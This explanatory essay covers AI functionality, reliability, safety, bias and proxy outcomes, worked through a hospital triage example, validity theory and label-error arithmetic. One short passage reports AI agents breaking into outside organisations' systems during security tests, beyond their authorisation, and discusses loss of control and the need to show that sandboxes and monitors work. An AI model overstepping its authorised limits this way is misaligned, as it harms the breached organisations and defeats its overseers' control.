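# Whether AI systems work: functionality, reliability and safety as distinct from bias, and the role of proxies

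## What do functionality, reliability, safety, bias and proxy mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems rank hospital patients, estimate which defendants will reoffend, screen job applicants and write software. Developers build most of them by machine learning. They collect recorded examples, pick something in those records for the system to match, and have a computer adjust a mathematical model until its outputs fit. The finished model turns new cases into a score, a label or a piece of text. People want to know whether the system does what its seller says, whether using it helps anyone, whether it behaves the same way twice, whether it can hurt someone and whether it treats some groups worse than others. A system can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. But the faults often have the same cause, which is that the developer had the model match a proxy, or stand-in, for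 what people wanted.

The definitions in this section use an invented example. A company sells a triage tool to hospital emergency departments. When a patient arrives, a nurse enters the complaint, blood pressure and a few other readings. The tool adds age, postcode and past visits from the patient's record and returns an urgency score from 0 to 100. Staff see the patients with the highest scores first. The company trained the tool on old records to predict which patients went to intensive care within 24 hours. In its brochure, however, the company promises that the tool identifies the patients who most need urgent care. That promise is the tool's *stated function*, which is what the developer or seller says the system does.

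### Five faults, one at a time

*Functionality* is whether a system can do the job its makers built it for or sell it for. *Effectiveness* is how much using the system improves the outcome people care about, compared with not using it. The two usually occur together, but not always. Suppose the scores bear no relation to urgency, though they are repeatable and equally uninformative for all patients. The software gives no score until the nurse has taken a full set of readings, so nurses who used to skip some readings now spot the sick patients themselves. They ignore the score, and fewer people come to harm. Using the tool is effective even though it lacks functionality. The example is contrived, but it shows why a better outcome does not prove that the tool's predictions produced it.

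A system's scores can put patients in the right order and still change nothing except how much the hospital spends on software, if experienced nurses were already putting patients in that order.

*Reliability* is how consistently the system performs across repeated runs, users, times and conditions. A tool is unreliable if its scores are right on average but vary for the same input, so that a patient with the same readings gets 72 on the first entry and 58 on the second. The department may still benefit from such a tool without anyone being harmed if the scores vary equally for all groups and nurses recheck anyone near the cut-off.

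*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm when people use the system in its real setting. A program could produce accurate and steady scores but, exactly as programmed, freeze a shared bedside monitor for ten seconds whenever it recalculates. A team resuscitating someone in the next bay would then lose sight of the heart rhythm. Engineers have long argued that reliability and safety are separate properties, and this program would be reliable without being safe.

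*Bias* is a systematic difference in errors or treatment between groups of people. Suppose nurses working alone missed 12% of urgent cases in each sex, and with the tool they miss 4% among men and 8% among women. Both sexes are better off with the tool, but it is biased against women. Statisticians also use "bias" for any error that leans in one direction, such as scoring every patient ten points too high, but that is not the sense used here.

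Real systems seldom have only one of these faults. Distinguishing them still matters when testing a system, because a system can pass a test for one fault and still have another. For example, an audit comparing error rates for men and women would not detect a problem with a tool whose scores are equally useless for both.

### Why functionality resists definition

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, considered three definitions of functionality and found problems with each. The dictionary definition is fitness for the product's intended use. They object that some intended uses are impossible. If the triage company sold an add-on that judged from a photograph whether a patient was lying about pain, better engineering would not fix it, because a face does not contain that information. This seems the weakest of their objections, since the definition still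 gives a clear result for an impossible use, which is that no product is fit for it. But the definition does not explain why the product fails, so the hospital cannot use it to decide whether to ask for a repair or give up on the task.

A second possible definition is that the product meets the vendor's performance claims. But the vendor chooses those claims, and a product can meet them without solving the problem. Suppose the vendor promises to predict intensive care admission correctly for 85% of patients. If one patient in twenty is admitted to intensive care, a program that predicts "no" for everybody is right 95% of the time. It exceeds the promised accuracy but is useless because it identifies none of the patients who will be admitted.

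Raji and colleagues thought it too broad to define functionality as meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake in the system. Patients expect privacy and an explanation as well as a correct ranking, so this definition would cover most of AI ethics, and functionality would no longer be a separate question. Lacking a precise definition, they built a taxonomy of failures.

The working definition above is close to the dictionary's but covers two jobs, the one the makers built the system for and the one they sell it for. The triage tool might be excellent at predicting intensive care admissions but mediocre at finding patients who need urgent care. A buyer who hears only that it predicts admissions well may assume that it also finds urgent patients well.

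### From goal to stated function

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) brought to computing an account of measurement that social scientists have used for decades. Many things that people want to measure, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness, cannot be observed. These are called *constructs*, and people have to infer their values from things they can observe, using assumptions about how the two are linked. Jacobs and Wallach call these assumptions a *measurement model*, and argue that many of the harms studied in research on algorithmic fairness come from a mismatch between the construct and the way somebody chose to measure it.

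They begin with height, where the assumptions are easy to see. Write h for a person's true height and ĥₙ for the n-th attempt to measure it. Then

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where εₙ is the error of that attempt. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many attempts settles on h. Heights on dating websites do not behave this way. Men and women both overstate their height there, but men do so more often and by more, so averaging ten thousand profiles gives a very precise wrong answer.

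The triage tool has more steps than a ruler.

| Step | In the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer patients die or suffer lasting harm while they wait |
| Construct | Urgency of medical need |
| Intended outcome, Y* | Serious deterioration unless treatment starts soon |
| Proxy outcome, Y | Admission to intensive care within 24 hours |
| Training signal | The yes-or-no entries for admission in three hospitals' records |
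| Model score | A number from 0 to 100 |
| Stated function | Identifies the patients who most need urgent care |

The step from goal to construct can go wrong before anyone works with data. If patients wait because the department has too few doctors, ranking them better may achieve little. People can also disagree about whether urgency covers severe pain or only danger to life. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want people to have that argument openly. They divide measurement into four levels: a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure what the definition names, and the resulting measurements. Someone with a kidney stone can dispute an explicit definition of urgency that leaves out pain, but will find it much harder to dispute that choice if it exists only as a column heading in a training file.

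Next comes the step from construct to *proxy outcome*, the recorded quantity that stands in for the *intended outcome*. The gap between them is *label error*. Admission to intensive care depends on how ill someone is, but also on free beds and on a doctor's view of who would benefit. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that only patients with Y* = 1 ever go to intensive care, and that a(x) is the share of such patients of type x who do. Then

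P(Y = 1 | x) = a(x) × P(Y* = 1 | x).

Suppose 30% of a group of fifty-year-olds and 30% of a group of ninety-year-olds are in real danger. If doctors send 80% of the endangered fifty-year-olds to intensive care but only 50% of the endangered ninety-year-olds, a flawless model trained on intensive care admissions will estimate the risk at 24% for the first group and 15% for the second. More records will make these estimates more precise but will not bring them closer to 30%.

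Good care widens the gap between the danger a patient was in and what the record shows. Suppose a patient arrives in danger, a nurse notices, and immediate antibiotics allow the patient to recover on an ordinary ward. The record shows no intensive care, so the model learns to give similar patients low priority. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Holstein and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in child protection. A model trained on what happened to families after an investigation, without accounting for how the investigation helped them, will screen out the families most likely to benefit from one.

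The *training signal* is whatever the developer adjusts the system to match or maximise, whether labels, human ratings or test results. It can differ from the proxy outcome because records are incomplete and contain mistakes. Patients who gave up and went home have no entry for intensive care, so the company must leave them out or guess their outcomes. Lenders see defaults only among the loans they granted. In one case that Coston and colleagues cite, differences between groups in a model's predictions looked notably smaller among approved applicants than among all applicants. Bookkeeping can also introduce errors. Jacobs and Wallach recount how Britain's Universal Credit system could count two monthly wages of £1,000, paid on 30 March and 29 April, as a single month's income of £2,000 and reduce the claimant's benefit.

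Machine learning engineers watch the step from training signal to model score most closely. A model may fit its data poorly, or fit a quirk of three particular hospitals. To check, developers hold back some records and see how well the model predicts them. This is a sound test of that step, but it compares the score only with Y, so a tool could pass it perfectly even if none of the earlier breaks had been fixed.

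A brochure may claim that a score identifies urgent need, without naming any hospital, when the evidence shows only that it predicts intensive care admission in three hospitals. Claims about language models can have the same problem. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points to announcements of general reasoning ability that rest on graduate-level exam questions. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the example of a system that is taken for an expert mathematician because it solves olympiad problems, although expertise also takes common sense and adaptability, which the problems do not test.

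### Proxy outcomes and proxy features

In discrimination law, "proxy" usually means a *proxy feature*, an input that stands in for a protected trait. For example, a bank that never asks about race but scores applicants by postcode may still sort them by race where neighbourhoods are segregated. A proxy feature differs from a proxy outcome, which is what the model learns to predict.

The triage tool has both kinds of proxy, and they need different remedies. Deleting the postcode doesn't fix the label error that comes from predicting intensive care admission, and replacing admission with a better record of deterioration doesn't remove the postcode from the inputs. The two proxies can also interact. If people from poorer districts get intensive care beds less often when equally ill, the postcode helps the model reproduce that pattern. Coston and colleagues draw a related distinction between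 "attribute misalignment", where the inputs are unsuited to the prediction, and "target misalignment", where the predicted quantity is not the one people intended. Their concern with inputs is relevance, not discrimination. An input tied to a protected trait can carry real information about the outcome. They note, for example, that race is a well-established risk factor for death from COVID-19, plausibly through access to healthcare, and that officials have weighed it in allocating help.

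### Kinds of validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure or model captures the construct it is meant to. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree. The next three kinds of validity provide evidence for it.

*Convergent validity* means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, as when the triage scores match the rankings of senior nurses who have not seen them. Agreement is weak evidence of validity if both measures share a flaw. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest as reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach expect it to agree with other tools that count arrests, and that agreement would hide the problem.

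*Discriminant validity* is evidence that a measure does not capture something it isn't meant to capture. If a triage score is lower for ninety-year-olds than for fifty-year-olds in equal danger, it partly measures how doctors ration intensive care.

A measure has *predictive validity* if it predicts related outcomes that its makers did not build into it, such as death within thirty days in the triage case. For example, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores the risk that a child will be removed from home. According to Coston and colleagues, its developers showed that the score also identified children more likely to need hospital treatment for injuries. Testing whether a model predicts the outcome it was trained on in held-back records is a different and easier test.

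*External validity* is whether a result also holds in other settings, such as a children's hospital, or at other times, such as two winters later. For Wallach and colleagues, this means re-examining validity whenever a measure is used in a new context.

A claim of effectiveness also requires that access to the AI caused the difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reserves the term "internal validity" for this causal question. For example, deaths may fall after a hospital installs the triage tool because the hospital also hired four doctors that month.

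Authors classify these kinds of validity differently. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists external validity alongside construct validity and leaves out comparison with a gold standard, because no established gold standard exists for properties such as an AI system's awareness of its own situation. A patient's urgency is a little easier to check, since deterioration is visible when it happens, but a hospital cannot observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment.

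### Two meanings of reliability, and two frameworks

In psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, a reliable measure is a repeatable one. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of a New York teacher whose effectiveness score, computed from his pupils' test results, rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Teaching rarely changes that much, so the measure was probably at fault. Engineers use "reliability" in a stronger sense. The international standard quoted in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. A triage tool that gave every patient a score of 50 would be perfectly repeatable, but it would not perform as any hospital requires. Even in the stronger sense, reliability depends on how the requirement is written. If a contract requires only predictions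 of intensive care admission, a tool can be reliable with its label error uncorrected.

Coston and colleagues set three minimum requirements for using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision. Validity means that the system does what it purports to do, with acceptable accuracy both in training and in real use, which is close to functionality. Value alignment means that its goals and behaviour comply with the collective values of the people concerned, including fairness and privacy. Reliability, in the psychometric sense, means that its output stays consistent across users, occasions and conditions. They hold that a highly unreliable measure cannot be valid, though a reliable one may be invalid. They call validity a prerequisite for values such as fairness, because value alignment is hard to assess when nobody knows what the system is predicting. That is a good reason to check validity first,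 but it does not show that every invalid system is unfair. The triage tool whose scores are equally useless for everyone is invalid without being unfair. Safety is not a separate requirement in their scheme, which they do not claim is complete.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives safety a heading. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

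- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST is revising the guide, partly because the White House told it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

In the 2023 text, NIST calls "valid and reliable" a "necessary condition of trustworthiness" and draws it as the base for the other characteristics. This wording makes validity a condition of trustworthiness as a whole, not of each other characteristic. The same chapter mentions systems that are inaccurate but secure, privacy-enhanced and transparent, which it calls undesirable.

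The definitions of validation and accuracy that NIST adopts leave room for the proxy problem. Validation means objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, which is close to the first definition that Raji and colleagues found incomplete. Accuracy means closeness to the true values or to "the values accepted as being true". Under that definition, a hospital that accepts intensive care admission as the true record of urgency could call its triage tool accurate.

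## Do debates about AI bias assume that the systems work?

People debating AI bias often assume that a system works and ask only whether it works equally well for everyone. Raji and colleagues call this the *functionality assumption* and think it is often false. They argue that people can weigh a product's drawbacks against its benefits only if it works, and that a product that doesn't work does not belong on the market.

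### Where the assumption turns up

Ethics guidelines are one example. Raji and colleagues report that in a published review of such guidelines, only one explicitly called for making sure that AI meets the public's expectations. Guidelines about trust mostly aimed to get people to trust AI. Raji and colleagues made a similar complaint about NIST, but that complaint is now out of date because NIST's 2023 framework puts validity and reliability at the base of trustworthiness. Even in 2022, they named exceptions, including the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for AI in medical software.

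Research on fairness often looks for the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, which assumes that the accuracy figure measures something worth keeping. An early method by Feldman and colleagues removed disparities between groups while preserving the order in which a model ranked people. That makes sense only if the model had ranked them correctly.

Hiring audits are the clearest case of checking for bias without checking whether a system works. Auditors mainly check the four-fifths rule, under which each protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If a screening tool passes 50 of 100 men, it must pass at least 40 of 100 women. Choosing applicants by coin toss would usually satisfy this rule. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, writes that vendors use bias audits as a selling point but, as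 far as he knows, have never let independent auditors test whether their scores predict job performance. When outsiders tested a video-interview product called Retorio, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate. This wasn't a full validity study, but a bookshelf seems unrelated to how well someone would do the job.

Critics of AI can also assume that the systems work. Raji and colleagues use Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats the seller's claims in order to warn about them. They mention Cambridge Analytica, which was notorious for its supposed power to influence voters through personality profiles, but whose product was barely better than chance at giving people the right personality scores.

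All this shows that the assumption is common, but Raji and colleagues did not count how many papers or policies make it.

### What 283 failures had in common

To show that the assumption fails in practice, Raji and colleagues used a database of AI incidents and controversies compiled by journalism professionals. They kept 283 of more than 800 cases, dating from 2012 to 2021. In each case they kept, the technology was described as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and a failure of the technology itself had caused the reported harm. They tagged each case with a cause, then merged and revised the tags in meetings until they had four families of failure. They illustrated these families with well-known cases from the press and academic literature.

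Some AI systems are meant to do impossible tasks. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on inferring criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics replied that the only plausible link between a face and crime lies in biased ideas of who counts as a criminal. The promise about bias was irrelevant because no software could do the task. Raji and colleagues also include tasks that are impossible in practice because the necessary data don't exist. They argue that predictive policing is one, since it needs accurate records of when and where crimes occur, while police records depend on which crimes victims report and where officers patrol. In such cases, the label error is too large for the model to represent what it is meant to, and the developer has no better proxy to use.

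Engineering failures happen when the task may be possible but the developer does it badly. In 2011 Idaho set out to build a formula to limit how much Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, spent on individuals with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some reported sudden, drastic cuts. The state told the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that the formula was a trade secret, but a court ordered the state to disclose it. The developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of entry errors and data that made no sense, and had built the formula on the rest. Even the staff who reviewed appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the results.

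Post-deployment failures happen under conditions that a product's developers did not prepare for. For example, a language model in Google's search engine handled negation poorly, so a person who asked what to do during a seizure got a list of things *not* to do.

Communication failures arise between the people who build a product and the people who buy it. In 2018 the ACLU ran Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, on members of the US Congress at its default setting, and it falsely matched 28 of them to police mugshots. A disproportionate share of the 28 were people of colour. Amazon answered that police should accept a match only at 95% or 99% confidence. But it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and at least one police client said it hadn't known it needed to change the default.

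The taxonomy shows the many ways AI products fail, but not how often. It includes the 283 cases because they went wrong and somebody reported them, and nobody knows how many products worked properly over the same decade.

### The case against predicting people's futures

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to a whole category of product. *Predictive optimization* is their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Software that chooses which streets to patrol falls outside the definition because it makes decisions about places.

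They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight that were widespread, consequential, still in use and well enough documented to study.

| System | What the developer wants to predict | Proxy outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or several referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
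| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining the firm | Whether to interview or hire |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out | Varies by school, for example enrolment until the next autumn | Whether to offer support |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Loan and interest rate |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Suicide risk | An assessment that the person was at high risk | Whether to ask for a welfare check |
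| Optum ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Entry to a programme for high-risk patients |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Policy and price |

Developers of these systems promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections, and the one about proxies undermines the first two promises. A model that predicts re-arrest accurately does not necessarily predict crime accurately, so the claim of accuracy is not fully supported. If the gap between crime and arrest is also wider for one race than for another, the claim of fairness fails too.

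Another objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model can give the same dropout risk score to a student who is failing her courses and to one who is moving to a different city, though tutoring would help only the first. The decision can also change the outcome, since high bail set because of a high predicted risk can make reoffending more likely.

Errors are inevitable, so people need a way to appeal. Proper appeals require staff, which reduces efficiency and the savings that made automation attractive. The remaining objections concern training data from the wrong population, the limited predictability of people's lives, conflicts between mathematical definitions of fairness, and people who change their behaviour to suit the score.

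Wang and colleagues checked the seven objections against the eight systems and reported evidence for all 56 combinations. For 34 of them, including all seven for Velogica, the evidence is only partial or circumstantial, meaning it comes from a closely related system or from their own analysis. They plausibly attribute many of the gaps to developers' secrecy, but secrecy does not show that a flaw exists.

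Wang and colleagues call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they instead say that normative concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms". They demand that developers justify these systems before using them, so that civil society doesn't have to prove harm afterwards. That demand doesn't depend on all 56 entries. The developer has the data and the model, and is usually the only party able to run the tests.

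Two of the four, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have made a similar argument to a wider public about "AI snake oil", meaning AI that does not and cannot work. In a 2019 talk, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, Narayanan separated tasks of perception, such as face recognition, from predictions of social outcomes, such as job performance. He said AI had improved quickly at perception because these tasks have a right answer, such as whether two photographs show the same person. For social outcomes, he cited a challenge in which 457 researchers tried to predict how families' lives would turn out, using 13,000 pieces of information about each family. Their best models hardly beat a linear formula with four variables. Similarly, COMPAS used 137 features to predict reoffending and was right about 65% of the time, while a formula using only age and number of prior offences was right about 67%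 of the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI Snake Oil*, writing that predictive AI "often does not work at all". The evidence from the talk supports the narrower claim that machine learning adds little to a short formula for these tasks. The formula may still be useful, since Narayanan noted in 2019 that simple formulas often predict better than experts with years of training.

### Compared with what, and for whom?

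A tool that barely beats a two-variable formula might therefore still beat a judge. Narayanan discusses a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' decisions with the predictions of an algorithm they had built. In a simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. On this evidence, giving up prediction could leave both crime and jailing higher than they need to be.

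Narayanan doesn't dispute the result but replies that it leaves open how dangerous someone must be before detention is justified. Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even a short jail stay so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify it, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. A simulation also leaves out how judges use the scores. After Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban counties did.

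People can also disagree about what a product is for. Narayanan suspects that employers buy unproven screening tools because the tools save money and provide a legal defence. Such a tool works for the employer even if it picks applicants no better than chance.

Raji and colleagues accept that people will dispute what counts as accurate, but say that a seller's claim is often easy to test. This is a good reason to hold companies to the function they state. Deciding whether to stop using a product that falls short is harder than Raji and colleagues suggest, because its decisions then go back to a judge, a rule or a caseworker, any of which might do worse. Wang and colleagues allow for this, and say that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm. For scarce college places, they suggest a lottery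 among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

### When the failure falls on one group

Bias and malfunction can be the same fault. In the Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for classifying faces as male or female failed most often on darker-skinned women. Suppose a company tests such a program on 1,000 photographs, 50 of them of darker-skinned women, and the program gets 15 of those 50 wrong and 10 of the other 950. The company can truthfully advertise 97.5% accuracy, though the program failed on 30% of the darker-skinned women. Comparing results between groups would reveal this problem, which an overall test of functionality would miss.

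Raji and colleagues cite this kind of failure and say that malfunctions often affect some groups more than others. They could reply that the program doesn't work for darker-skinned women, so a proper test of functionality would cover each group. But that makes a comparison between groups part of the test, and researchers looking for bias found the fault. Narayanan likewise credits the fairness movement with some repairs, citing a CV screener that Amazon scrapped after finding gender bias in it.

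A fairness result means little until someone knows what the score measures, so functionality comes before fairness in this limited sense. But investigators don't have to finish testing whether a system works before they look at bias, because testing for one problem may reveal the other. Coston and colleagues put validity questions even earlier, when an organisation is deciding whether to build the tool.

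### Systems that do wrong by working

Narayanan predicted in 2019 that face recognition would become much more accurate, and said that this was "exactly why we should worry". If a government can identify everyone at a demonstration, the system works, and improving it makes it more dangerous. Narayanan also asks readers to imagine that COMPAS had shown no racial disparity. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*, a review of the snake oil book, adds that who controls AI, and for what purpose, matters as much as when it works.

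Raji and colleagues can accept all of this, because they call functionality a "necessary first step" and do not claim that a working product is harmless. But functionality need not come first in every case. A legislature can decide that it doesn't want the police to scan crowds without waiting for an accuracy test. And if opponents of the scanning rely only on false matches, their case weakens each time the software improves.

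High accuracy in a laboratory doesn't show that police can use face recognition well. Raji and colleagues cite documents showing that Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their face recognition searches in one year. Such photographs greatly raise the chance of identifying the wrong person.

### Capable systems and loss of control

In hindsight, the 2022 paper's weakest claims are about the dangers of very capable AI. Raji and colleagues called it "extremely premature" to fear an agent so intelligent that people lose control of it. They argued that worries about badly specified goals assume the industry can make AI carry out any clearly stated goal, and that a system must work before it can work too well. By 2026 AI systems were highly capable, and that summer OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during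 security tests.

Their argument had a gap even in 2022. People can lose control of a system even if they could never make it do whatever they asked. This can happen when the system is good at getting things done and its developers can't keep it within limits. For example, an agent that breaks into a company without permission is competent at hacking, but it has failed at its job if the job includes staying within its authorisation. It is dangerous because it has that skill and doesn't stay within its limits.

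However, progress in AI agents is little evidence that the eight systems in the table work. A more powerful model still can't learn information from a defendant's file that nobody recorded there, and it doesn't correct errors in the labels.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that people can and should remain in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. The break-ins don't refute this long-run view, but they make it harder to take human control for granted. A sandbox (a closed environment for testing software) or a monitoring program also has a stated function, and its developer should have to show that it works.

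## How can one proxy harm fairness, effectiveness or both?

Training a system on the wrong outcome may make it favour one group, help nobody, or both. The result depends on how the label error, meaning the gap between the recorded outcome and the intended one, varies from person to person. Suppose the records miss half of all cases. The system may still pick the right people if the records miss half the cases in every group, but it may pass over a group entirely if they miss a larger share of that group's cases than of another's.

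### Splitting the error

Let x stand for everything the system knows about a person, and let E mean an average. Given enough records, a flexible model trained to minimise squared error on the proxy outcome Y settles on f(x) = E[Y given x], which is the average of Y among people with inputs x. The buyer wanted E[Y* given x]. The difference between the two is the label error at x:

b(x) = E[Y − Y* given x]

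The model's miss for one person then has two pieces:

Y* − f(x) = (Y* − E[Y* given x]) − b(x)

The first piece is whatever the inputs cannot predict, and it averages to zero among people with the same x. Squaring the miss gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term also averages to zero, because b(x) is a fixed number for each x. What remains is

E[(Y* − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y* given X)] + E[b(X)²]

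The first term is irreducible error, which no model with the same inputs could remove. The second is the price of using the proxy.

Now divide people into groups A and B. Write p(A) for group A's share of the population, m(A) for the average of b in that group and v(A) for the variance of b within it, and do the same for B. The price of the proxy is then

E[b²] = p(A) × [m(A)² + v(A)] + p(B) × [m(B)² + v(B)]

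With m for the average of b over everybody, the squared group averages split once more:

p(A) × m(A)² + p(B) × m(B)² = m² + p(A) × p(B) × [m(A) − m(B)]²

The proxy's error has three parts. The first is a shift common to everyone, m², as when records understate all risks by 20 percentage points. This makes any fixed cut-off inaccurate but doesn't change the ranking. The second is the difference between the groups' average errors, which makes the scores unfair. The third is variation in the error within groups, which can put members of the same group in the wrong order.

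A proxy can therefore be very inaccurate without favouring either group, if m(A) = m(B) and the other parts are large. Favouring one group always adds to the squared error, because the total includes any difference between the group averages. But effectiveness depends on what happens to people, and unfair scores sometimes do not reduce the number of people helped, as an example below shows.

Equal group averages do not guarantee fairness either. A model could be exact for group A but give everyone in group B that group's average score, which is too low for the sick and too high for the healthy. The errors in B would average to zero, yet the system would identify the sick only in A. Squared error is also a crude measure of harm, because it gives errors of the same size equal weight whether they lead to a death or a needless appointment.

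### When the record is a yes or a no

Many records hold only a yes or a no. Let η(x) be the true probability that Y* = 1. Let α be the false-positive rate, the chance that someone without the outcome has a "yes" in the records, and let β be the false-negative rate, the chance that someone with the outcome has a "no". A "yes" can arise in two ways, so

P(Y = 1 given x) = (1 − β) × η(x) + α × (1 − η(x)) = α + (1 − α − β) × η(x)

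Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a version in which both rates may vary with x. The earlier formula for intensive care admission is the case where α is zero and β is the share of endangered patients whom doctors do not admit.

Coston (2026) recounts in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to flag fraudulent benefit claims but used any inaccuracy in a claim as the proxy outcome. Honest mistakes therefore counted as fraud, which made them false positives. Investigators later found that the algorithm made systematically more errors for some groups, which differed by characteristics including disability and age. A group that makes more honest mistakes than another has a higher α.

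With constant error rates α and β, how the scores rank people depends on the factor 1 − α − β. If it is positive, people with a higher true risk get higher scores. If it is zero, everyone gets the same score and the records contain no information about who is at risk. If it is negative, the ranking is reversed.

Suppose a hospital has 400 patients and 200 places in a programme that prevents serious deterioration. Groups A and B each have 200 patients. A blood test divides each group into 100 patients with a true risk of deterioration of 0.6 and 100 with a true risk of 0.2. Without help, 160 patients will deteriorate, 80 from each group, and these are the people in need. The hospital trains a model on the blood test and group membership, with past emergency readmissions as the proxy outcome, and gives the places to the patients with the highest scores.

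| Records of deterioration | Scores in A | Scores in B | E[b²] | Places for A and B | People in need reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 | 100 and 100 | 120 |
| Half the cases missing in both groups | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 and 100 | 120 |
| Half missing in A, nine-tenths in B | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.06 and 0.02 | 0.106 | 200 and 0 | 80 |
| Coin flips | 0.5 for all | 0.5 for all | 0.05 | About 100 each | 80 on average |

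When the records are complete, the 200 patients at higher risk get the places, and 60% of them are in need. This is the best the hospital can do with its blood test.

When half the cases are missing in both groups (α = 0, β = 0.5), every score halves and the order stays the same, so the programme still reaches 120 people. However, if the hospital admitted only patients with a score above 0.5, it would admit nobody, because the highest score is 0.3. The hospital can fix this by moving the cut-off. Putting η = 0.5 into the formula gives a new cut-off of (1 + α − β)/2, which is 0.25 here. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) give the same cut-off in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. They also show that a developer can optimise a model's ranking on such records without knowing the error rates, but needs some knowledge of them to optimise most other measures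 of performance.

Suppose instead that patients in group B usually go to a different hospital when they deteriorate, so the records miss 90% of their cases. A low-risk patient in A now scores 0.1 and a high-risk patient in B only 0.06, so group A gets all 200 places. The proxy harms fairness, because the programme reaches all 80 people in need in A and none in B. It also harms effectiveness, because 80 is no more than the hospital would reach on average by drawing lots.

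If the records were as random as coin flips (α = β = 0.5), every patient would score 0.5 and the hospital would have to draw lots. It would treat the groups alike and reach 80 people on average, 40 from each group.

The ranking from halved records is perfect and the one from coin flips is useless, yet both have the same total error, E[b²] = 0.05. Total error is therefore a poor guide to how many people a ranking will help. The part of the error due to the difference between group averages can also be misleading. With the unequal records, it is only 0.0064 of the total 0.106, yet group B loses every place.

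A proxy can also be unfair without making a programme less effective. Suppose the records are complete for A but miss half the cases in B, and there are only 100 places. High-risk patients score 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B, so all the places go to A and the programme reaches 60 people in need. High-risk patients in both groups have the same true risk, so no other choice would reach more people in need on average, but patients in B get no places.

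All these counts rest on the assumption that the programme helps everyone in need and that staff follow the scores, but accurate scores do not guarantee either. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool suggesting the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored its suggestions.

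### When more information makes predictions worse

In the example with unequal records, the hospital could improve its model by withholding group membership from it. The model would then average the two groups and give every high-risk patient a score of 0.18 and every low-risk patient a score of 0.06. The places would go to the right 200 people, and the programme would reach 120 in need instead of 80. The scores would still be too low, but the total label error would fall slightly, from 0.106 to 0.098.

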